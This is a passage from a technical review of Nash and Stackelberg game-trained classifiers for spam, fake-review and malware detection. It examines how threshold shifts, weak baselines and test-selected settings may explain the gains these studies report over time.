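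However, Nash logistic regression clearly beat both standard learners in both sets of experiments, so a handicap in the baselines could explain its advantage only if it affected both learners under both tuning procedures. Possible handicaps are that, in all of these experiments, the standard learners had no intercept, used a threshold of zero and trained on samples that were half spam.

### What the t-tests measure

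The 20 training samples behind each t-test all come from the same few thousand emails. If 65% to 77% of those emails were spam, as in the full collections, two samples of 400 drawn from 4,000 emails would share about 44 to 56 emails. Samples drawn from 2,000 would share about twice as many. This overlap makes the 20 classifiers somewhat more alike than classifiers trained on separate emails.

The test mail is a bigger problem, because all 20 classifiers sort the same emails. The t-test therefore shows whether the lead would probably persist if the experimenters drew another 400 emails from the same old mail and tested on the same later mail. It does not show whether the lead would persist with another provider or in a different year. Using 100 draws instead of 20 would reduce the lead needed for a win by more than half, but it would add no information about how spam changes.

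A single large spam campaign can therefore produce a highly significant result. Take an invented period with 8,000 emails, 5,600 of them spam, in which one sender sends 500 copies of a new template. Suppose both methods wrongly block 200 legitimate emails and catch 4,800 of the other spam emails, but the equilibrium-trained classifiers also catch the new template, which the standard ones miss. Their F-measures are then 0.955 and 0.906. If the template falls on the same side of the threshold in nearly all 20 draws, the difference is highly significant, although it depends on one decision by one sender. (A period of the provider's mail has about 8,300 emails.)

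The 20 periods are not independent tests either, because the same 20 classifiers sort the mail in all of them. If the oldest emails of a collection suit one method, that method may lead for years. A word that spammers stop using in the third period may also stay out of use in the next seventeen. The 62 decisions in a count such as 57:5 come from only four streams of mail. If each collection counts as one observation, even a method that leads in all four does not reach the usual 5% significance level, because one of two equally good methods would lead in all four by chance one time in eight.

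The number of comparisons is less of a concern. The Stackelberg paper compares seven methods, which makes 21 pairs and 1,680 tests, and the journal version of the Nash paper has 15 pairs and 1,200 tests. Neither paper mentions correcting for multiple comparisons. The roughly four results per pair expected by chance should divide about evenly between wins and losses. They could affect the order of methods with similar results, but they do not explain counts like 72:0.

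The pairing in the thesis's t-tests may also be a problem. If Brückner reused the baseline classifiers from the Nash experiments, as seems likely, and then trained the Stackelberg learners on new samples, the tests pair classifiers that learned from different emails.

A stronger test would train classifiers at several points in each collection, for example on the oldest emails and then on those from each following half-year, and evaluate each classifier on the mail that came next. The provider's collection is long enough for about five such starting points. They would still belong to one stream of mail, but the results would no longer depend on which emails arrived in the first few weeks of June 2007.

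### How a lower threshold raises the F-measure

Because the training samples were balanced and the later mail was mostly spam, a classifier could win consistently without ranking messages any better. Suppose that spam scores and legitimate scores follow two bell curves of equal width, and that a classifier trained on a balanced sample puts its threshold halfway between them. It blocks 93.3% of spam and 6.7% of legitimate mail. Lowering the threshold, without changing any weights, can raise those rates to 96.3% and 11.2%.

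| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spam blocked | 93.3% | 96.3% |
| Share of legitimate mail blocked | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| F-measure, 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails | 0.933 | 0.928 |
| F-measure, 7,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate emails | 0.951 | 0.958 |

The lower threshold reduces the F-measure by 0.005 on balanced mail but raises it by nearly 0.007 on mail with 70% spam, though the two differ only in their share of spam. In the second case, the filter catches 210 more spam emails and wrongly flags 135 more legitimate ones. If the standard deviation across draws were again 0.01, a lead of nearly 0.007 would count as a win in every period.

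The formula for the F-measure explains why. It can also be written as

F = 2 × (spam emails blocked) / (all spam emails + all emails blocked)

If the filter blocks one more email that has a probability p of being spam, the numerator of the F-measure rises by 2p on average and the denominator by 1. This raises F whenever p is greater than F/2. For a filter with an F-measure of 0.90, blocking any email that is more than 45% likely to be spam therefore raises the F-measure. If 70% of later mail is spam and the classifier trained on a balanced sample, an email that the classifier gives a score of 26% has a probability of about 45% of being spam. The best cut-off on the classifier's own scale is then 26%, but the standard learners used 50%.

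This may also help explain why Nash logistic regression beat logistic regression on the provider's later mail but did worse against the simulated passive sender. Changes in the mail are one possible reason, but the later mail was also mostly spam, while only half of the passive sender's emails were.

The bell curves give a rough estimate of how much this matters. Suppose the whole loss of 0.033 came from a lower threshold. On unchanged mail with 70% spam, the same two classifiers would differ by only 0.005, and with 77% spam the one with the lower threshold would lead by 0.002. It would also block 15% of legitimate mail instead of 4%. The different class shares could therefore remove almost all of the loss. A clear lead would still require some drift, but any drift that lowers the scores of spam would be enough, whether spammers are avoiding the filter or have started advertising new products.

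These calculations do not prove that the measured gains came from the threshold. Real scores do not follow neat bell curves, and the papers do not report precision or recall for the time-ordered tests, which would have been the simplest check. If the equilibrium-trained learners had higher recall and lower precision than the standard learners, a threshold shift would be the first explanation to consider. Higher values of both would be hard to explain by a threshold shift alone.

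### The missing controls

The most important missing control is a standard learner with an adjustable threshold. The experimenters could have chosen its threshold on the 2,000 hold-out emails, which they had already labelled, and kept it fixed throughout the test. Weighting spam more heavily in training would have a similar effect, and the learner's cost function already contains the factors c₋₁,ᵢ for this purpose. To match a collection with 70% spam, each of the 200 spam emails would get a weight of 0.0035 and each of the 200 legitimate ones 0.0015, instead of 0.0025 for all. Brückner and colleagues note that their theory allows any positive weights, but they set them equal because they had no information about the costs of particular emails.

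A second control would use a measure that does not depend on the learner's threshold. One is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen spam email gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. Another is the share of spam that a filter catches when it blocks a fixed share of legitimate mail, such as 0.1%. The second is closer to what a provider needs, and the researchers describe handling legitimate mail correctly as potentially business-critical. When Rota Bulò and colleagues tested feature-space attacks at a fixed false-alarm rate, the Nash SVM had no advantage over the standard SVM on spam.

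Of the published results, those for the linear-loss Stackelberg learner come closest to a threshold control. But without an intercept, the learner's weights differ from those of logistic regression, so it can't replace the direct test.

Researchers now expect such controls in this kind of study. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2022) describes ten common pitfalls and shows that they are widespread in 30 papers from leading security conferences. Three of them apply here: unsuitable baselines, unsuitable performance measures, and parameters that depend indirectly on the test data. The email experiments largely avoid the third. The experimenters did not use the parameter values that were best on the test mail, and the time-ordered split keeps later emails out of training. A small exception is the vocabulary, which excludes every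 word that occurs only once in the whole collection, including the test mail. This benefits all the methods and probably has little effect. The first two pitfalls are harder to dismiss, because every standard baseline has the same fixed threshold and the only performance measure is sensitive to it.

### In defence of the experiments

The experimenters treated the methods alike in many respects. In each comparison, every classifier learned from samples of the same size and composition and had its threshold at zero, and the experimenters tuned the standard learners too. A balanced sample is reasonable when no one knows how much spam will arrive in future. A threshold chosen on early mail could also become outdated, so a game that gives the right tilt in advance would be useful even if it did nothing else. But the game needs a value for ρ₊₁, which the experimenters could not get from the hold-out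 mail.

Brückner and colleagues reported that negative finding themselves, and they used one fixed value for four very different collections. Choosing a value for each collection with knowledge of its later mail might have produced larger gains, so their results may be conservative in this respect. They also added a control for the Nash SVM's new loss function to the journal version.

The minimax-robust results provide some evidence against a pure threshold effect. Deleting words only from spam lowers the scores of spam in training, so the SVM for invariances with feature removal should compensate by leaning towards "spam", as the Nash-trained learners do. Yet it did no better than the standard SVM and far worse than Nash logistic regression. However, it may have leaned less than the Nash-trained learners, or training against 25 deletions may have damaged its weights enough to cancel the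 benefit of leaning.

Adding the missing baseline would take little computing time today, but it would require reimplementing the learners. The journal's web page for the article by Brückner and colleagues doesn't link to any code. The papers describe the algorithms in detail, but not the grids of candidate settings. Other researchers can obtain the TREC 2007 collection, but it has the least drift of the collections. They are unlikely to have access to the service provider's mail, where the reported gains were largest.

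## Tests on email and fake reviews by other research groups

Two other groups have since tested the 2011 Stackelberg learner, each time comparing it with a new algorithm of their own. One group is based mainly at the University of Southampton, the other at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. Neither used the service provider's mail or repeated the original protocol, so their tests can't confirm the original win counts. But they can show whether training against a modelled sender also helps when other researchers use different data and features.

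### Fifteen years of email, seventeen of reviews

Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, keep the order of play of the Stackelberg game but change what the data generator can do. Instead of altering existing emails, it writes new spam by choosing how often each word occurs. For each word in each new email, the program draws a random number v between 0 and 1 and sets the word's feature to

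t(v) = ½ · (1 + tanh(α(v − β)))

When α is large, this function is almost a step from 0 to 1 at v = β. If β = 0.9, about one generated email in ten contains the word. The data generator picks α and β for every word to minimise the logistic loss of the new spam, with no penalty for moving away from real spam. The learner trains on both the real emails and the generated spam.

The email data are 68,338 messages from the 2006 and 2007 TREC collections, dated 1993 to 2007. A second data set contains 3,185,845 genuine and fake Amazon reviews of mobile phones and accessories from 1998 to 2014. In each data set, the oldest 2,000 items form the training set, and the rest form one test set per year. The features record the presence or absence of the 1,000 most common words in the training set. This design avoids two weaknesses of the original experiments, in which the test data influenced the vocabulary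 and the training sample was artificially balanced.

The origin of the emails is less clear. In a follow-up paper, the Southampton group gives the same total, 68,338, for the 2006 collection alone, with dates ending in 2006. The Shenzhen group counts 37,822 emails in TREC 2006 and 75,419 in TREC 2007, with spam making up about two thirds of each. Yet in the follow-up paper, the Southampton group reports that spam makes up only 20.7% to 39.4% of its yearly test sets. The group may have filtered the mail or swapped the labels, but it doesn't mention doing so in either paper.

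### The P4 score

Benfield and colleagues replace the F-measure with a score called P4, which counts both classes equally. TP is the number of spam emails blocked, TN the number of legitimate emails delivered, FP the number of legitimate emails blocked and FN the number of spam emails delivered:

P4 = 4 · TP · TN / (4 · TP · TN + (TP + TN) · (FP + FN))

P4 is the harmonic mean of four shares: precision, recall, the share of legitimate mail that gets through, and the share of delivered mail that is legitimate. A filter that blocks everything has TN = 0, so its P4 is 0, but its F-measure would be high if most of the mail were spam. P4 also stays the same if spam and legitimate mail swap labels, so the doubt about the labels doesn't affect the scores.

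P4 still depends on the threshold. In the earlier bell-curve example with 70% spam, lowering the threshold would raise P4 from 0.921 to 0.928, and would also raise the F-measure. With 30% spam, the same shift would lower P4 from 0.921 to 0.898. If the reported shares of spam are right, a learner that just labels more mail as spam should therefore score worse on these test sets unless the mail changes. This makes the class shares a less likely explanation for gains here than in the original experiments. A lower threshold could still help in years when spam has drifted towards lower scores.

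### Losses in early years, gains in later ones

On the email data, standard logistic regression gets steadily worse over the years. The new game-trained classifiers are not noticeably better up to 2001, and are generally worse, but they outperform logistic regression in later years. Benfield and colleagues attribute the early losses to the generated spam not resembling the mail of those years. On the review data, the new classifiers lose to or tie with logistic regression in 2004 and 2005 and do consistently better afterwards. The scores appear only as curves, so the size of the gains is hard to judge.

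This order of events fits the theory better than a lead in every period would, but it doesn't show that the generated spam resembles later spam. Stronger regularisation, or any other training that made the classifier rely less on the details of the oldest mail, could produce the same pattern.

How the new model compares with the 2011 Stackelberg model depends on how much spam the data generator adds. The experimenters tried seven amounts, from 5% to 25% of the spam in the training set. On email, the new model beat the 2011 model in every year from 2003, but only "for at least one value" of this amount. On reviews, the 2011 model beat all seven versions of the new model from 2004 to 2006. At least one version matched or beat the 2011 model in every year from 2007, and all seven matched or beat it from 2012 to 2014.

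Beating the 2011 model with at least one value is weak evidence if nobody chose that value in advance. If the 2011 model and the seven versions were equally good and their yearly scores differed only by chance, at least one of the seven would beat the 2011 model in a given year with probability 7/8. If the years were also independent, the chance of this happening in all five years from 2003 to 2007 would be (7/8)⁵, or 51%. Picking the best version also inflates the apparent gain. If chance variation in each score has a standard deviation of about 0.01, the best of seven equally good versions will score on average 0.0135 above their true level.

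The seven versions probably resemble one another more than they resemble the 2011 model, so they offer fewer than seven separate chances, and 51% is too high. But the same problem affects any setting chosen by its test results. A mail provider has to pick one amount before the later mail arrives, so it can't wait to see which works best in 2005. Benfield and colleagues describe no validation set that could have guided the choice. The lead on reviews from 2012 to 2014 is more convincing because it doesn't depend on this setting.

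Smaller amounts generally gave better results, and the best came from 5% or 7.5%. The 25% amount gave the worst email results in every year except 2003. Since 5% was the smallest amount tested, an even weaker adversary might have given better results.

### Where the search starts

The results also depend heavily on the starting values of β. The most reliable approach was to start with the word frequencies in a random subset of the training data, so that the data generator begins with something like real spam. (The printed formula sets β to the share of emails containing the word, but elsewhere β determines the share without it, so this may be a slip.) Five random subsets still gave visibly different results over the years. The starting value of another variable in the algorithm also mattered, with no clear pattern, and the paper recommends trying several values.

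The equations suggest why the starting point matters so much. If changing a message carries no penalty, the best spam against a given linear filter contains every word that lowers its score and none that raises it. No spammer would send such a message, and the learner would gain little from training against it. The useful classifiers must therefore come from solutions in which the data generator's messages have stayed fairly close to real spam.

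The algorithm can easily stop at such a solution. It starts with α = 1,000, which makes the step in t(v) so steep that the function is flat beyond about 0.005 on either side of β. If none of a word's random numbers fall in that narrow range, small changes to its β have almost no effect on the generated emails. The algorithm looks for points where the slopes are zero, so it may accept a value close to the start even when the data generator has a much better move. A useful control would be to train standard logistic regression on the same real emails plus the spam generated before the game changes anything.

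Benfield and colleagues conclude that their model can consistently predict an adversary's movements "under certain choices of the start point". A provider would need to know which start points work, and would face the same difficulty as in setting the change penalty.

The paper attributes the lead over the 2011 model to weaker mathematical assumptions, in particular to allowing the data generator several equally good moves. The example in its proof doesn't support this explanation, because the two sets of parameters in it produce exactly the same email and so give the learner the same loss. The improvement more likely comes from the new way of generating spam, the choice of settings or the starting points.

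### Limiting how far a message can move

The same group acknowledges in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) that an unrestricted data generator may produce nonsense. The new version gives the generator between one and ten real training messages to alter and limits how much it can change each one.

The features now come from BERT, a language model that here turns each text into a vector of 512 numbers. Texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The limit uses cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. The experimenters required a similarity of at least 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999 between the original and the altered message, which allows angles of up to about 26, 8 and 2.6 degrees.

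In the paper's example, rewording a warning about a compromised account leaves a similarity of 0.992 to the original, while replacing it with random letters leaves 0.735. The strictest threshold, 0.999, would therefore rule out a rewording that the paper presents as realistic. (The example uses vectors of 128 numbers instead of 512, so the values may not carry over exactly.) The experimenters still chose 0.999 for their final comparison, and 0.9 consistently gave the worst typical results. As in the 2024 tests, the classifier performed better when the data generator changed the data very little.

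The limit is also loose because cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so the data generator can multiply all 512 numbers by the same positive factor without changing the similarity. The classifier's formula has no intercept, so the score changes by the same factor. The generator can therefore shrink the vector of a spam message with a score of 4 until its score is almost 0, where the classifier is undecided. The altered vectors don't have to correspond to any text a person could write.

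The weight given to the altered messages is also unclear. In the main text, the learner's objective adds up the losses on all messages, so one altered message among some 2,000 would hardly matter. The appendix averages the losses on altered and unaltered messages separately and adds the two averages. If the experiments used that version, a single altered message counted as much as all the unaltered ones together.

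#### Results with the best settings for each year

The experimenters again trained on the oldest 2,000 items and tested year by year, using reviews only up to 2012. They tried 1, 2, 5 and 10 altered messages with each of the three similarity thresholds. For the main comparison, they started the search from the weights of standard logistic regression and plotted the best classifiers for each year. They describe no separate validation set.

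In this comparison, both of the group's models beat logistic regression in every test year, on emails and on reviews. But each year's result for these models comes from whichever of the twelve combinations did best that year, while logistic regression stays the same throughout. This inflates the models' lead, as in the 2024 comparison, and may also explain why the early losses in those tests don't appear here.

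A second set of results shows the size of the effect more clearly. Benfield and colleagues trained the restricted model from 100 random starting points for each of several settings, took the median P4 score in each year, and measured how far these medians were from logistic regression's scores.

| Altered messages | Similarity threshold | Distance from logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.0068 |
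| 2 | 0.999 | 0.0147 (0.0137 in a second comparison) |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.0211 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.0214 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.0196 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.0203 |

The distance is a Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared yearly differences. The email data have eight test years, so with a norm of 0.0214, the average difference is at most 0.0214/√8, or about 0.008 per year. For the setting chosen for the final comparison, with two altered messages and a threshold of 0.999, it is at most about 0.005. The norm also doesn't distinguish gains from losses. With ten altered messages, the median classifier did best in 2001 and 2006, but in 2002 and 2003 it did worse than the versions with fewer altered messages.

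The restricted model's clearest advantage over the unrestricted one is its reliability. Its results varied much less across 100 random starts, so a user would have to try far fewer starting points. Benfield and colleagues describe its improvement in accuracy as smaller. However, a model that stays close to logistic regression would naturally give stable results, and stability alone doesn't make it better than logistic regression.

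#### How the 2011 model did

The 2011 Stackelberg model beat standard logistic regression on email in many test years, which partly supports the original finding on data that another group prepared. It generally did worse than both of the new models, except in 2006. On reviews, it showed little or no improvement over logistic regression.

Benfield and colleagues suggest that the 2011 model fits the BERT features badly because it measures changes by ordinary distance rather than by angle. The model's settings may also have been poor. The paper doesn't explain how the experimenters chose them, and they had less reason to tune a baseline carefully than their own method.

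The choice of features may matter more than equilibrium training. Logistic regression's performance on the reviews gradually declined after a poor first year when it used word features, but not when it used BERT features. The BERT data came from the same source and covered most of the same period. If a different representation of the text removes most of the drift, there is less need to train a classifier to anticipate it.

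### Training on one collection and testing on another

The Shenzhen group tested whether a classifier trained on one email collection works on another. The group published the experiment in 2025, in *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation*, and again in an extended version by Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems*. The results are identical to the last digit, so they count as one experiment, although the first paper mentions up to 9,000 word features and the second up to 3,000.

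According to the 2026 version, the experimenters drew 500 emails at random from one collection, trained every method on them, and tested on the rest of that collection and on three others. They repeated this with ten random samples. They compared two standard learners, an SVM with hinge loss and logistic regression, with the 2011 Stackelberg model and with a modified version of it trained by their own algorithm. Each comparison used the same loss for all methods. The table gives the published averages over all four test collections, as accuracy / F1 in percent.

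| Trained on | Loss | Standard | 2011 Stackelberg model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2006 | Hinge | 81.0 / 76.2 | 85.1 / 83.3 | 85.5 / 84.7 |
| TREC 2006 | Logistic | 73.6 / 64.2 | 82.6 / 81.9 | 83.1 / 82.5 |
| TREC 2007 | Hinge | 57.7 / 24.7 | 62.3 / 39.7 | 67.5 / 49.5 |
| TREC 2007 | Logistic | 57.6 / 24.8 | 76.9 / 75.9 | 75.7 / 74.6 |
| Enron | Hinge | 72.3 / 54.7 | 74.1 / 60.0 | 75.9 / 63.3 |
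| Enron | Logistic | 71.3 / 54.2 | 76.8 / 65.3 | 77.4 / 66.1 |
| LingSpam | Hinge | 57.1 / 67.3 | 64.6 / 67.7 | 75.0 / 68.8 |
| LingSpam | Logistic | 52.8 / 65.8 | 72.9 / 51.1 | 72.9 / 51.3 |

Both game-trained models have a higher average accuracy than the standard learner in all eight comparisons, and a higher F1 in seven. These averages include the collection used for training. On the other three collections, the modified model is 5 to 27 percentage points more accurate than the standard learner. These are by far the largest gains in any of the email tests.

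#### Baselines that put almost everything in one class

The gains are so large partly because the standard learners sometimes fail completely. The SVM trained on TREC 2007 has an accuracy of 16.6% on LingSpam, the same as the share of spam in that collection, so it must have labelled practically every email as spam. That would give an F1 of about 28% for detecting spam, but the published F1 is 0.3%. The published F1 must therefore measure how well the classifiers recognise legitimate mail, unlike the F-measure in the original experiments.

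Logistic regression trained on LingSpam makes the opposite error, labeling almost all TREC 2006 mail as legitimate. Its accuracy is 34.5%, close to the 34.1% share of legitimate mail. It still gets an F1 of 51.0%, so its higher average F1 in the last row of the table is not evidence that it is a better filter.

A poorly placed threshold probably explains much of this. The standard learners use the default settings of the scikit-learn software library, which include an intercept. An email from an unfamiliar collection may contain few of the words that carried weight in training, so its score stays close to the intercept. TREC 2007 is about 67% spam and LingSpam is 83% legitimate, so the intercept learned from each collection pushes unfamiliar mail towards that collection's majority class. The formulas for the game-trained models have no intercept, so unfamiliar emails start from a score of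 zero.

Another difference is that the library's standard SVM class uses a nonlinear kernel by default, while the game-trained classifiers are linear. If the games' regulariser is the usual squared length of the weights, it is also five to ten times as strong as the library's default for 500 emails. The experimenters left the standard learners at their defaults but set their own algorithm's step sizes separately for each source collection and loss, and they don't explain how they chose them.

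The results on unseen emails from the source collection also suggest that the baseline is weak. Even though nothing about this mail has changed, the modified model beats the standard learner in six of eight comparisons. With the hinge loss on LingSpam, its accuracy is 99.4%, against 95.7% for the standard learner.

Another feature of the modified model could help even without an adversary. The model penalises the sender only for changes along the 100 directions in which the training emails vary most, known as principal components. The sender can make changes in other directions without penalty and could exploit any weight the learner gives those directions, so the learner's best response is to rely mainly on the 100 components. Training a standard classifier on the same components would show how much of the gain comes from this simplification. Cao and colleagues have published their code,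 so this control and a linear baseline without an intercept should be fairly easy to add.

#### Why this is not a test over time

Two collections can differ for reasons other than spammers' attempts to avoid filters. The legitimate mail comes from different people writing about different subjects, and the share of spam may differ. Some of the tests also use spam that is older than the training spam. LingSpam, for example, was already available in 2000, but it is used to test classifiers trained on TREC 2007.

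Transfer between collections is still useful to measure, because a new email provider may have to start with a public data set and needs a filter that works on unfamiliar mail. But a filter could improve on this test by handling new topics better, without getting any better against senders who adapt.

Training on TREC 2006 and testing on TREC 2007 comes closest to a test over time, although these are two separate collections. In this test, the game-trained models lose their advantage over the standard learner. With the hinge loss, the standard learner has an accuracy of 89.3%, the 2011 model 89.2% and the modified model 87.3%. With the logistic loss, the standard learner has an accuracy of 88.5%, while the two game-trained models have only 78.9% and 79.5%. The F1 scores of the logistic game-trained models are also much lower, although the logistic Stackelberg learner was the strongest of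 its kind in the original experiments.

### When the adversary moves first

In all of these tests, the learner moves first. In 2009, Wei Liu and Sanjay Chawla proposed a game that Benfield and colleagues class among those in which the adversary moves first. The adversary then has to choose its changes without seeing the new classifier and anticipate how the learner will respond. This order may suit a provider that retrains its filter often, because the learner then responds to spam that has already changed.

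Benfield and colleagues cite this work for its order of play but don't test it, so they report no results from it on time-ordered email. A fair test would also need a different design, because a classifier that stays fixed for years cannot show the benefit of responding to new spam. The experimenters would have to retrain the classifier at regular intervals and compare it with a standard learner retrained on the same mail.

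### The tests side by side

The gains in the table are those of each group's own new model over the standard learner.

| Test | Data | Split | Standard baseline | Choice of settings | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benfield and colleagues, 2024 | 68,338 emails, 1993–2007 | Oldest 2,000 for training, later mail by year | Logistic regression, word features | Seven amounts of generated spam compared on the test years; no validation set described | None or a loss up to 2001, gains later |
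| Benfield and colleagues, 2024 | 3,185,845 reviews, 1998–2014 | Same | Same | Same | Loss or tie in 2004 and 2005, gains later |
| Benfield and colleagues, 2025 | 68,338 emails, 1993–2006 | Same | Logistic regression, BERT features | Best setting shown for each test year | Gain in every year; median over random starts differs by at most about 0.008 P4 per year on average |
| Benfield and colleagues, 2025 | Reviews up to 2012 | Same | Same | Same | Gain in every year |
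| Cao and colleagues, 2026 (same results in 2025) | TREC 2006, TREC 2007, Enron, LingSpam | 500 random emails from one collection, tests on all four | SVM and logistic regression at default settings | Step sizes set per collection and loss; method not stated | 4 to 20 points of average accuracy; a loss of 2 to 9 points from TREC 2006 to TREC 2007 |

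## Malware: tests over time and against altered working files

Malware is a natural second test for equilibrium training. Its authors lose money when a detector blocks their programs, public archives record when each file appeared, and checking whether an altered program still runs is easier than checking whether a reworded advertisement still sells. However, a brief search found no study that tests a Nash-trained or Stackelberg-trained learner on malware newer than its training files. One may exist, but the evidence here comes from two related methods.

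Researchers call malware detectors "hardened" if they are trained by either of two methods. The first, adversarial training, is a minimax-robust method that fits the detector to the most damaging permitted version of each training file. The second retrains the detector in rounds on files that a simulated attacker has altered to get past it. If the attacker weighs its own gains and costs and responds optimally to each new detector, the rounds approximate a Stackelberg game, as in the email tests by Li and colleagues. If its only goal is to evade detection, they approximate adversarial training.

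### Retraining as an approximation to Stackelberg play

Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) come closest to Stackelberg training on malware in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*. In their setup, the detector commits first, and the attacker then picks the best alteration of each malicious Windows program. They approximate the solution by retraining a random forest (a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees) in rounds against an automated attack tool.

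The experiment was run separately on three malware families. Against the standard forest and a forest retrained only once, up to 90% of the altered programs escaped detection. After repeated retraining, between 0% and 1.89% escaped, and the attacker needed up to a hundred times as many attempts per success.

The same tool produced the attacks for training and testing, so the result resembles the "rewriting" condition in the email simulations, where the sender does what the learner expects. Jurečková and colleagues divide their files into training, validation and test sets but do not describe splitting them by date. Their attacker can change a file without penalty as long as it still works, which makes the game closer to minimax-robust training than to the Stackelberg game with logistic loss. As in Li and colleagues' method, every round adds only malicious examples, which should make the detector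 flag more programs, both malicious and harmless.

Jurečková and colleagues also describe NashAE, a 2025 detector for malware in encrypted network traffic that approximates a Nash equilibrium. Its game is also minimax. Nash and minimax strategies coincide in zero-sum games, so NashAE is not a test of whether modeling an attacker whose interests are not simply the opposite of the defender's helps.

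### How the choice of test files inflates scores

For years, studies of malware detectors reported near-perfect scores, partly because they mixed old and new files. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of this mixing on two well-known detectors, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. The detectors were DREBIN, a linear SVM on binary features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid, a random forest that uses patterns in how an app calls system functions.

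The table gives F-measures. The malware share is the same in training and testing.

| Test design | DREBIN, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | DREBIN, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation with mixed dates | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Training on newer apps, testing on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
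| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

With a realistic share of malware, the time-ordered split lowers DREBIN's score from 0.91 to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's from 0.83 to 0.32. Malware comes in families of similar programs. Cross-validation usually puts some members of each family in the training set, but a detector in use has to recognise families that did not exist when it was trained.

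With 90% malware, the scores give almost no evidence that the time-ordered split does little harm, because a detector that labels every app malicious would score 0.95, about the same as both detectors. With 10% malware, that detector would score only 0.18.

The two middle rows are also relevant to the email tests. Both detectors score higher on apps older than their training data than on newer ones. The Shenzhen group's tests on spam that predates the training spam may therefore be easier than a test on future mail. When harmless and malicious files come from different periods, a detector can learn to recognise the period instead of the malware. The Mailinglist collection avoids this problem because its spam covers the same years as its legitimate mail.

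Regular retraining does not fully solve drift. The extended version of the malware study, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

### The ELSA competition: attack and drift on separate tracks

If hardening prepares a detector for real changes in malware, the detectors that best withstand simulated attacks should also do well on later files. The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), a research network, held a competition that tested both abilities. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes its rules and results from the winning team's point of view.

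Every detector was trained on 75,000 Android apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malicious, and tested on apps from 2020 to 2022. On the two attack tracks, a detector was allowed to wrongly flag at most 1% of 5,000 harmless apps. One attack directly changed up to 100 feature values of each malicious app, with access to the detector's scores. The other altered the apps themselves while keeping them working, without any information about the detector.

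The drift track had no attacker and no limit on false alarms. Its metric was "area under time" (AUT), a single number summarising the F-measure over successive test periods.

| Detector | False alarms | Unaltered malware detected | Detected after feature-space attack | Detected after problem-space attack | Drift track (AUT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.7927 |
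| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% | 0.7819 |
| SecSVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 5.4% | 11.7% | 0.7705 |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.4% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 0.7597 |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% | 0.6155 |

DeepTrust passes each app through a sequence of adversarially trained neural networks. It won the feature-space track, but its problem-space result was outside the official competition. SecSVM is a linear SVM whose training spreads the weights evenly over the features. SVM-CB limits the weights of features that were unstable in the past, and C-PCT is a network trained on new data while preserving its earlier correct predictions.

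DREBIN, the only detector here with no protection against attack or drift, came first on the drift track but missed almost all malware under either attack. DeepTrust detected nearly as many working altered apps as unaltered ones. On later apps, it scored 0.011 below DREBIN, and SecSVM, a linear classifier with evenly spread weights, scored another 0.011 lower. The team reasonably concludes from DeepTrust's small deficit that hardening did little harm over time, though it did not help either.

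#### More malware caught, more false alarms

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues compared an ordinary neural network with an adversarially trained one that had the same architecture and learned from the same apps. The adversarially trained network detected 84.2% of unaltered malware from 2020 to 2022, and the ordinary one detected 75.4%. But the adversarially trained network also wrongly flagged more harmless apps, 1.56% compared with 0.38%.

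These rates make it possible to calculate what happens to 10,000 later apps of which 1,000 are malicious.

| | Ordinary network | Hardened network |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious apps flagged | 754 | 842 |
| Harmless apps flagged | 34 | 140 |
| Precision | 0.957 | 0.857 |
| Recall | 0.754 | 0.842 |
| F-measure | 0.844 | 0.850 |

The F-measure rises by 0.006 even though the network raises four times as many false alarms. A lower threshold would produce the same pattern of higher recall and lower precision. To test this directly, one could lower the ordinary network's threshold until it also flagged 1.56% of harmless apps, then compare how much malware each network detects.

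This kind of shift may also help the hardened network resist attack. After 25 feature changes, the hardened network detected 37.7% of the malware and the ordinary one detected 15.3%. The difference is probably too large to come from the threshold alone, but the two networks again had different false-alarm rates.

### Seven hardened detectors over three years

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study of hardened detectors over time. They used 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, 10% of them malware. They trained seven types of detector on apps from a single year, hardened each in 15 rounds of retraining on altered malware, and calculated the F-measure on later apps. They did this for two training years, with ten random seeds each.

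The table gives their F-measures in percent, for the first month after training and summarised over three years.

| Detector | First month: standard | First month: hardened | Three years: standard | Three years: hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 81.7 | 73.7 | 25.8 | 25.0 |
| SecSVM | 78.7 | 60.8 | 24.7 | 32.2 |
| Random forest | 83.3 | 81.8 | 23.5 | 31.8 |
| DeepDrebin | 79.4 | 80.1 | 24.7 | 29.0 |
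| RAMDA | 80.9 | 79.6 | 23.9 | 28.5 |
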